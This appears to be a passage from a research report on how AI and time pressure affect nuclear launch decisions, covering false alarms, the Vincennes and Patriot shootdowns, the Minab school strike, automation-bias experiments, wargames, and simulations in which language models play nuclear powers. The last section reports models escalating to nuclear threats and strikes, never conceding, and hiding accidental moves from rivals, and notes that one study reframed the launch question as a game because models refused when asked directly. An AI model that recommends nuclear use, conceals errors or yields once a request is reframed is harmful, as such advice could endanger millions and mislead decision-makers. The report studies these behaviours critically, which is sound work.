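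### False and excessive information removes minutes

Checking doubtful information can also take up a leader's time. If each claim takes two minutes to check and the same staff have to check three, one after another, they use six of Blair's seven minutes. Agahi makes the related point that more information does not necessarily lead to better decisions. The confidence scores and explanations that DIU requires might speed up the checking, but only if staff have time to read them.

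Some of the false information may be deliberate. The Tsinghua paper suggests that states could protect their nuclear forces from AI reconnaissance by deceiving it or attacking its sensors. A state might do this only to hide its missiles. But if the other side also uses the affected software for attack warning, its warning staff could see false signs of attack preparations, or lose sight of forces they had been watching and assume those forces are preparing to attack.

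Fabricated videos or messages would probably do most of their damage by making leaders think an attack is more likely, so that they find a later false alarm far more convincing. This may be easier than faking the same missile attack on separate satellites and radars, which is difficult. No known nuclear alarm began with AI-generated material, so this pathway has the least direct evidence.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns

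On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which was automated but not AI in today's sense, had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, told the captain that the airliner was descending and might be a fighter. He fired about seven minutes after it took off. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had led the crew to misread its data.

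The case shows that correctly sorted data may not help if people under attack misunderstand it. The same could happen in a nuclear warning centre. The incident took about as long as Blair's schedule gives a president to decide. But the captain was protecting his own ship against a single aircraft and had little chance to consult anyone, whereas a nuclear warning would go through several command posts.

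On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot air-defence system wrongly classified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at radars. The crew trusted the system and shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about one minute to decide, that the battery lacked links to the wider network and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and said the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

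These shootdowns are closer to nuclear warning than the *Vincennes* case, because in both a Patriot battery and a warning centre, software classifies an object in flight and staff have very little time to check the result. The isolated battery also lacked the second source of data that had exposed most nuclear false alarms. However, a Patriot crew may lose as many people by ignoring a real missile as by shooting down a friendly aircraft, whereas a president who fires by mistake starts a nuclear war. The Patriot cases are therefore good evidence that rushed crews accept wrong classifications, but poor evidence that a president would act on one.

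### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late September. Most of what is known about it comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. Several Indian news outlets relayed Bloomberg's findings, so their reports do not independently confirm them.

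The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards site. Walls had separated it from the compound since about 2017, and images from the following year showed a football field. An analyst noted some of the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. Targeting officials reportedly used satellite images about seven years old.

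AI was part of the targeting process, but nobody has shown that it chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that planners used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the campaign, while US commanders say people made the final decision. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because Maven may have worked as Palantir intended while staff relied on it for something else.

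It is harder to say whether a slower process would have spared the school. The wrong entry was in the database before anyone used Maven, and a person with more time might have trusted it too. But a recent image would have shown the playground, and none of the specialists who assess the risk to civilians reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut the number of these specialists. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and Zee News cites an unnamed source who says the function has found some anomalies.

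The strike is weak evidence about how a president would respond to a missile warning. Commanders chose the pace of the campaign, the target was a fixed building, and the error was years old. The strike is better evidence of what organisations do with the time that software saves. Planners worked in minutes instead of hours, but they did not use the time saved for a check that would have caught the mistake. If a warning centre used faster software in the same way, the president might get the warning sooner but with less human checking.

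The closest nuclear parallel to Minab is the unintended bombing of nuclear launchers in a conventional war. A database that failed to show a school for years could also fail to show that a missile base had taken on a nuclear role.

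## Studies of people: surveys, simulated launches and wargames

The 2013 model had no data on how often leaders launch nuclear weapons in response to a serious false alarm, because no leader has ever done so. Researchers cannot observe presidents in that position, so they study how other people make similar decisions in surveys, simulations and wargames. Some of these studies also measure whether people trust AI too much, which matters if warning staff or leaders will rely on it.

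The debate about AI and decision time tends to merge three claims: that people choose differently under time pressure, that they choose differently when AI advises them, and that AI advice sways them more when they are short of time. To separate the three, an experiment needs four groups, with a short or a long deadline and with or without AI advice. If *r* is the share of each group that decides to fire, the extra effect of combining advice with a short deadline is

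$$I = (r_{\text{short, AI}} - r_{\text{short, no AI}}) - (r_{\text{long, AI}} - r_{\text{long, no AI}})$$

Suppose that with 20 minutes to decide, 5 per cent of people fire without AI advice and 10 per cent fire when the AI wrongly reports an attack. With five minutes, the shares are 10 and 30 per cent. The short deadline alone adds 5 percentage points and the bad advice alone adds 5, but together they add 25, so *I* is the remaining 15. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies described below has all four groups in a nuclear setting.

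### Following AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on AI advice in a military task. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer.

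Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 19 per cent for participants least familiar with AI, rose to a peak of 29 per cent at intermediate familiarity, and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. An index combining familiarity, knowledge and experience gave a similar curve, rising from 20 to 25 per cent and then falling to 16 per cent.

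Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They argue that people who know a little about AI overestimate both the technology and their own grasp of it. If the pattern holds for senior officials, those with a passing knowledge of AI would be the most easily swayed. But the switching rate also counts people who used the AI well by switching to correct advice. Participants had good reason to listen to an adviser, because even with no time limit they correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, hardly better than tossing a coin.

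In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin dealt with the first problem by counting right and wrong advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. They used only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the AI's answer against a guide.

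Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate how readily people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

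More than one person checks a warning at a warning centre. If officers at two command posts each had an 8.3 per cent chance of accepting the same false classification, and judged it independently, both would accept it only 0.7 per cent of the time. Their independence is doubtful if the same software gives both the same confident answer.

The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had completed its testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they cannot prove it. It could also be because the cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right against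 52 per cent for the public, or because they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools had become much more common.

In both groups, participants seemed to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That would matter for decision time, because faster software saves no time if warning staff do not believe it. But the figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and 44 per cent of these rounds included AI advice. That makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the paper reports 516, so the count seems to include nearly all of them. If so, many of the people recorded as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start. The count of people who switched to a wrong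 answer does not have this problem.

Neither experiment covers the most likely mistake with software that discards false missile tracks, which is that it fails to report a real missile and nobody looks for it. Participants always saw the aircraft before hearing the AI's advice, so the experiments could measure only how often people accepted a wrong answer, not how often they missed something that the AI had not flagged.

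### Deciding against a clock

The aircraft experiments did have a time limit, but they cannot isolate its effect. Participants had 10 seconds per aircraft in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones, which also hid more of the aircraft. The harder rounds always came last, when people may have been tired or more practised. Participants switched more often in those rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4.1 points after human advice. Any of these three differences could explain the increase.

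Of the results in these studies, the two figures come closest to testing whether pressure makes people lean on AI in particular. They show no sign that it does, since the difference between them is small enough to be chance. But this evidence is weak. The time limit applied to the first answer, which people gave before any advice arrived, and in the hardest rounds one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so following the adviser was often sensible.

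The study closest to a president's actual situation is a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the president's code card. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH) created it. Each participant wears a headset and plays the president. In the scenario described in IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, early warning systems report that missiles are heading for the United States, and the president has 15 minutes to respond. The retaliatory options would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

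Weiner and Kütt collected their data from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with them. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The researchers ran one experiment and two controlled observations to learn which options people consider valid and what information and advice they look for. They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide in the rational way that US nuclear policy assumes. Weiner and Kütt (2025) released transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, so other researchers can check that conclusion.

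The simulation shows how people behave under a 15-minute deadline, but the project's summaries do not report a comparison with a longer one, so it is unclear how much of the poor reasoning was due to time pressure. The same people might have reasoned badly even with an hour, since few of them would have thought about nuclear strike options before. The simulation also probably understates the time pressure of a massive Russian attack, in which a president would have about seven minutes to deliberate after the briefing, according to Blair's schedule.

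Weiner said in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* that he and Kütt hoped to raise awareness of the dangers of current US nuclear policy as well as to learn how people behave. Global Zero campaigns against nuclear weapons. This does not make the data wrong, but a scenario written to show that the time is too short may leave out things that would help a president, such as an adviser who insists that waiting is possible.

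### Threats to let a machine fire

A government could also use AI to shorten decision time on purpose. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up the chance to reconsider, which may make the threat more believable to an enemy. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested the idea on 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. Every participant first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then a threat from Vladimir Putin to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. In one version of the threat,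 Putin kept the decision to fire, while in the other an AI system would fire automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of the public saw one version, and the MPs saw both in random order.

In the first survey, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, and 56 per cent thought so after an explicit nuclear threat. The explicit threat also reduced public support for defending Estonia with missiles and aircraft from 54 to 45 per cent.

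Automating the threat had a further effect, but it differed between the two surveys. In the first, people who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. The second used milder wording, which left out the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defend Estonia was no longer statistically significant.

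| MPs' answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Average estimated chance of accidental use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

*Source: Schwartz and Horowitz.*

The MPs did not find the automated threat noticeably more believable, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it, a difference of ten or eleven people in a sample of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

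Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) restated the findings for a wider audience in August 2026 in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Taken alone, that claim goes further than the MP results, since the MPs were not more convinced. The researchers say so later in the article and describe effects of 9 to 13 points as "meaningful but modest". Cambridge University Press had published a version of the study, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), online in January.

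Schwartz and Horowitz also discuss whether an enemy would believe an automated threat, a problem their experiment removed by design. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and that the automated system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this because it would be unlikely to let an enemy inspect the software. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to claim they have such systems when they do not. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that a threat can make a target hesitate even if the target does not fully believe it. This is plausible, but their participants never had to judge a doubtful claim.

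The main worry for decision time is how such a system would respond to a false alarm. In the first survey, members of the public put the chance of mistaken nuclear use 13 points higher when a machine was in charge. The MPs saw no significant difference, perhaps because they assumed that a government would test the system thoroughly. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended because officers compared the warning with other data. An automatic system would need to make that comparison itself, and its designers would have to anticipate the fault that caused the false alarm.

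### A wargame about weaknesses in nuclear command

People in a real crisis usually decide in groups and face the consequences of their earlier moves, conditions that a survey cannot reproduce. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included military officers, government officials and academics from several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. Jacquelyn Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that she usually puts four to six people in a group and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister.

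The teams played a milder crisis and a more severe one. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

| | Own nuclear command is vulnerable to cyberattack | Own command is not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Team can hack the rival's nuclear command | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Team cannot hack it | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

Schneider and colleagues found that the teams able to hack their rival took the bigger risks. These teams were drawn to counterforce attacks, meaning attacks on the rival's nuclear weapons and command system, and to raising their nuclear alert level. The vulnerable teams showed no immediate push towards firing first. Many scholars had expected them to be the dangerous ones, because a government that might lose control of its weapons has a reason to use them early.

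This is some evidence against the model of reciprocal fear, in which each side attacks because it fears being attacked. At least for cyber weaknesses, confidence seems to have been more dangerous than fear. AI that was expected to find an enemy's mobile launchers might produce the same confidence, though the wargame did not include such AI.

Some vulnerable teams also authorized lower-level commanders in advance to fire, or relied on automated launch, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. Schneider and colleagues think this could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons. These measures addressed a real problem, since extra decision time doesn't help a leader who cannot reach the forces, but they also removed the leader's chance to question a false warning.

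Schwartz and Horowitz report from the same study that between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams able to hack their rival launched a nuclear attack in one of the scenarios. If the 115 teams were spread evenly, each condition had about 29, so these percentages correspond to roughly three to six teams per condition, few enough that a couple of unusually aggressive teams could have doubled the figure.

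Players in the wargame also knew for certain whether they had a way into the rival's system. Real officials would be less certain, and the layout of the rival's network would matter. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a highly centralised command network can encourage a deliberate nuclear attack, while a complex one that mixes nuclear and conventional functions makes unintended escalation more likely.

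### The combination these studies leave out

| Study | Nuclear setting | Was the deadline varied? | Was AI varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | No | Only together with image quality | Yes, as an adviser |
| Kahn and colleagues | No | Only together with image quality | Yes, as an adviser |
| Weiner and Kütt | Yes | No comparison reported | No comparison reported |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Yes | No | Yes, as the one who fires |
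| Schneider and colleagues | Yes | No | No, but teams could choose automation |

There is good evidence that AI advice changes people's choices, but it comes from experiments in which people identified aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz studied AI in a nuclear setting, but there the AI made threats and did not advise anyone. The evidence on time pressure in a nuclear setting comes from people struggling with one deadline. The aircraft experiments provide weak evidence that AI advice does not sway people more when time is short, and the nuclear studies do not address this question.

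The European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank, wants governments to fund wargames that would fill this gap. Its paper *Play to prevent* argues that repeated, controlled games could show how people and AI work together under pressure before a real crisis. It mentions an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI in nuclear command, which was a structured discussion and not an experiment.

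Such a test could use warning officers instead of a president. They already rehearse false alarms, and a researcher could randomly give some crews an AI assessment and some crews two minutes less time. But the results would probably be secret, and the crews would know it was a drill.

### Standing in for a head of state

Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public. Researchers often defend this by pointing to a comparison of 162 pairs of experiments on elites and the public. In over 98 per cent of the pairs, an experimental change pushed both groups in the same direction, and in almost 90 per cent the effect was about the same size. Schwartz and Horowitz cite this comparison but add that other studies have found relatively large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions.

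Their own results show such a gap. Automation raised the public's estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by about 12 points in the first survey, but raised the MPs' estimate by less than one point. The first survey's wording differed from the MPs' version, but the second survey used the MPs' wording and still found an effect on the public. Surveying only the public would have overestimated how much automation makes a threat believable to politicians. The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did.

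Officials are easier to recruit for these studies than one might expect. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* describes members of Congress from both parties and more than 30 senior staff trying the virtual reality simulation over four days. However, this was a demonstration for volunteers rather than an experiment, and members of Congress have never had to authorise a nuclear strike.

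The best stand-in depends on whose decision is being studied. Cadets are a reasonable substitute for the junior officers who monitor warning screens, and identifying aircraft resembles part of that job. The wargame's mixed teams resemble a cabinet with hours to argue. No participant in these studies closely resembles a president, who is usually much older than a student, has spent a career making political decisions and knows that the order will be obeyed.

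Averages are also less useful for a decision that one person makes. If 10 per cent of participants in a simulation fired on a false alarm, a given president might still be almost certain to wait or almost certain to fire, and the country would not find out which until an alarm came. Studies of many people can show how widely reactions vary, and wide variation would be an argument against leaving the decision to one person.

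### When nobody can be hurt

Nobody dies if a participant makes the wrong choice, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. A player might fire out of curiosity or boredom. Another might hold back because researchers are watching and a launch would look bad. Fear could make a real president act rashly or refuse to act.

This problem is greatest in surveys. Scientific American describes a 2017 study in which Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would use a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 American troops. About 56 per cent approved if the strike killed 100,000 Iranians, and about 48 per cent approved if it killed two million. In both cases, around 59 per cent would have supported a president who ordered it. Answering took no courage, and Iran could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons in the scenario. The figures show that many people do not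 rule out nuclear use on principle, but they do not show that half of the respondents would give the order.

Schneider and colleagues argue that wargames come closer to reality because players spend hours in the crisis and have to persuade one another. They cite Schelling, who recalled that participants in his games came to see the events as real or possible. Virtual reality is meant to achieve the same effect through sight and sound. Both methods probably make people take the task more seriously, but even absorbed players know they will go home afterwards.

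Participants in a simulated nuclear crisis also expect an attack, whereas a president woken at three in the morning has good reason to expect another computer fault. In the earlier formula for how far to believe an alarm, the prior probability π of an attack might be one in a million on a quiet day, but for a participant it is close to one in two or higher. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how readily a leader would believe a warning in peacetime, and be a better guide to a severe crisis.

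Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves. If the lack of real stakes raises every team's rate of firing by 10 percentage points, the difference between teams with and without a cyber weapon stays the same. So it is reasonable to conclude from the wargame that such a weapon encourages risk-taking, but not to use its 11 to 21 per cent in the 2013 model as the chance that a leader would fire. Even the comparisons become doubtful where fear is part of the effect, as it is with time pressure, because a countdown in a game may be merely exciting, while a real one might affect decisions far more.

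## Simulations in which language models decide

Researchers can put a language model through a simulated nuclear crisis hundreds of times, which they can't do with a president, but the results describe only the model's behaviour. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat games without human players as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement. These experiments therefore cannot supply the probability that a leader launches in response to a false alarm, which is missing from the 2013 model. They are better evidence of what advice a leader might get from a language model in a crisis.

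### Experiments in 2024 and 2025

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models make decisions for eight invented nations, in scenarios that included an invasion and a cyberattack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models produced rare violent or nuclear outliers. Rare escalations with no clear pattern are harder for users to allow for than a slight, consistent bias towards force, which they could learn to discount.

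In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared how models and 214 human participants handled a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues summarise the result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) as showing that models can be more aggressive than national security experts and that models' answers shift when the scenario changes. The 2024 game had no nuclear options, so it does not show whether experts would have been slower than models to use nuclear weapons. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a simulated crisis, or running it again unchanged, changed what models decided.

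Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 test of 12 later models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1, that produced results similar to Rivera's. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning does not by itself prevent a model from making catastrophic choices.

Elbaum and Panter were more optimistic in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They made two simple, non-technical changes to Rivera and colleagues' design, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. Their result is encouraging for anyone who controls the set-up, but it also suggests that other small changes can probably increase escalation.

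### Payne's 21 simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other had a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

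Each turn had three stages. The models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne had assigned each action a number that the models could not see.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
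| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic pressure up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, a demonstration and threats |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 to 725 | Further nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 to 950 | Threats to destroy cities and a final warning |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

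*Source: Payne.*

The side that chose the higher value gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game, so escalating was a good way to win. No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this remarkable and somewhat alarming, but under these rules a model that conceded would usually have lost territory. Panda and Reddie suggest that training data also influenced the models, which learn from a literature on nuclear strategy that is mostly about threats and resolve, and from public statements in which governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

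Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond a first nuclear signal in 40 turns. But the count covers every action valued at 450 or more, so it seems to include the threats at 850 and 950, which involve no detonation. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives the same 95 per cent as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes. The share with actual nuclear use may be lower.

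A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose 450 or higher in at most 11 per cent of its actions. Both figures can be right, because a game of average length contains about 32 actions. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reaching that level, the share of games with at least one would be

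$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

The post's main complaint is about accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, never lower. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars, by raising GPT-5.2's choices of 950 and 725. Only Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately. Some of Payne's footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose it too, but his main results and his popular summary, King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, attribute both of GPT-5.2's wars to accidents.

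The accidents produced one finding relevant to inadvertent escalation. A model learned when its move had been accidental and was prompted to consider telling the rival. No model told its rival, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. The rules may explain this, since looking reckless could be useful in the game. A real government would have stronger reasons to admit a mistake, although India took two days to admit one in March 2022.

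### With and without a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, open-ended | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Median peak level, open-ended | About 850 | 175 | – |
| Median peak level, deadline | About 850 | 900 | – |
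| Average level of all actions, open-ended | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average level of all actions, deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |

*Source: Payne. Wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.*

In the games with a deadline, Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent and GPT-5.2's rose from 0 to 75 per cent, but only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much. Its average action had been far milder than the other models' and became about as severe as theirs. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 cautious until defeat looked certain, though he cannot verify this from outside OpenAI.

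The median peak of 900 includes the two accidents. If the levels GPT-5.2 chose on those turns were its highest in those games, the median falls to about 790, still far above 175. The accidents therefore explain little of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

The win rates are weaker evidence. Randomly splitting Claude's 12 results into two groups of six would produce a gap this large about 6 per cent of the time. The figure is also about 6 per cent for GPT-5.2's gap, with its results split into four and eight. The two models' results are also not independent, because much of the reversal comes from games they played against each other. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline.

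The deadline games also had different stories: a race for minerals, a feared first strike, a threat to the regime and a military standoff. The open-ended games were about an alliance under strain or a rising power challenging a declining one. In the first-strike game, each model was told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In the regime game, the models were told that all options must be considered. A model that used nuclear weapons after reading either prompt may have been responding to the story rather than the deadline.

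The minerals scenario is the most useful of the four because its prompt does not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still peaked at 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. But the model was also told that the winner would take everything, so both the stakes and the deadline had changed. Payne mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated. Those rounds allow a fairer comparison, but he gives no separate figures for them, and his appendix does not list the scenario among the open-ended games.

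Even a clean comparison would not have measured decision time. Payne counted the deadlines in turns, and a model on the last turn went through the same three stages as on the first, with no less time to check anything. The game does not simulate the situation of a president with seven minutes, who has to decide before some of the evidence arrives.

The side that held more territory at the deadline won, so a losing model had little to gain from restraint. On the final turn of the minerals game, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". By contrast, a president who lets a missile-warning window pass may lose the missiles in silos but still has the submarines, and nobody declares a winner at that minute. The deadline games may be a better guide to a government that is about to lose a conventional war, although half of them ended more than two turns before the deadline.

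### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues tested the advice that language models give, instead of having them play out a simulation. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 are about escalation and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

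In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. ERNIE recommended a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 per cent. Both are Chinese models. Almost all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

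Averaged across models, the nuclear options accounted for 31 per cent of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take them into account. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option had less effect. This increased the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

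All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It sounds worse than it may be. If a model had a favourite answer to every prompt and gave it with the same probability *q* each time, then

$$q^5 = 0.43, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \approx 0.845$$

A model could thus give its most common answer about five times in six and still produce this result, but the disagreement is probably concentrated in the harder prompts. Some of it also comes from the test, which shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes word choice partly random.

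More worryingly, for 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek the share was 42 per cent. There is no human comparison, so nobody knows whether experts shown the same scenario five times would be more consistent. Consistency does not guarantee caution either, because Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

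### One model, three different results

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the choice to launch a nuclear strike in the last round of a contest between a nuclear-armed state and an enemy without nuclear weapons. Launching wins immediately, and the enemy cannot retaliate. Touchent told the models that the state's leadership expects to win and did not mention civilians. He presented the choice as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch.

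GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it reached the level of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Lead a state in a long crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state in a crisis with a final turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move against a defenceless enemy | 93–100% of answers |

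*Payne's figures use the threshold of 450, so they may include threats.*

The units differ, but not by enough to explain a range from under 2 to 100 per cent. The same model had learned from the same texts each time, so the many threats in those texts cannot explain the differences. The rules and wording of the task probably explain them. A percentage for how often "AI" uses nuclear weapons is therefore close to meaningless without a description of the game.

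Models also differ on the same task. When the nuclear-armed state was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent and GPT-5.2 launched every time. When launching was the only way to avoid defeat, Opus launched in 90 per cent of runs.

Touchent's main finding is that Sonnet's launch rate depends on language. When Sonnet was already winning, switching the prompt from English to Japanese cut the rate from 40 per cent to zero. With the prompt kept in English, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent concludes that the language of the reasoning drives the effect. But the rate with the English prompt had been 40 per cent without any such instruction, so asking for Japanese reasoning barely changed it, while asking for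 English reasoning more than doubled it. The instruction to write out all the analysis in English looks harmless, but it had one of the largest effects in the experiment.

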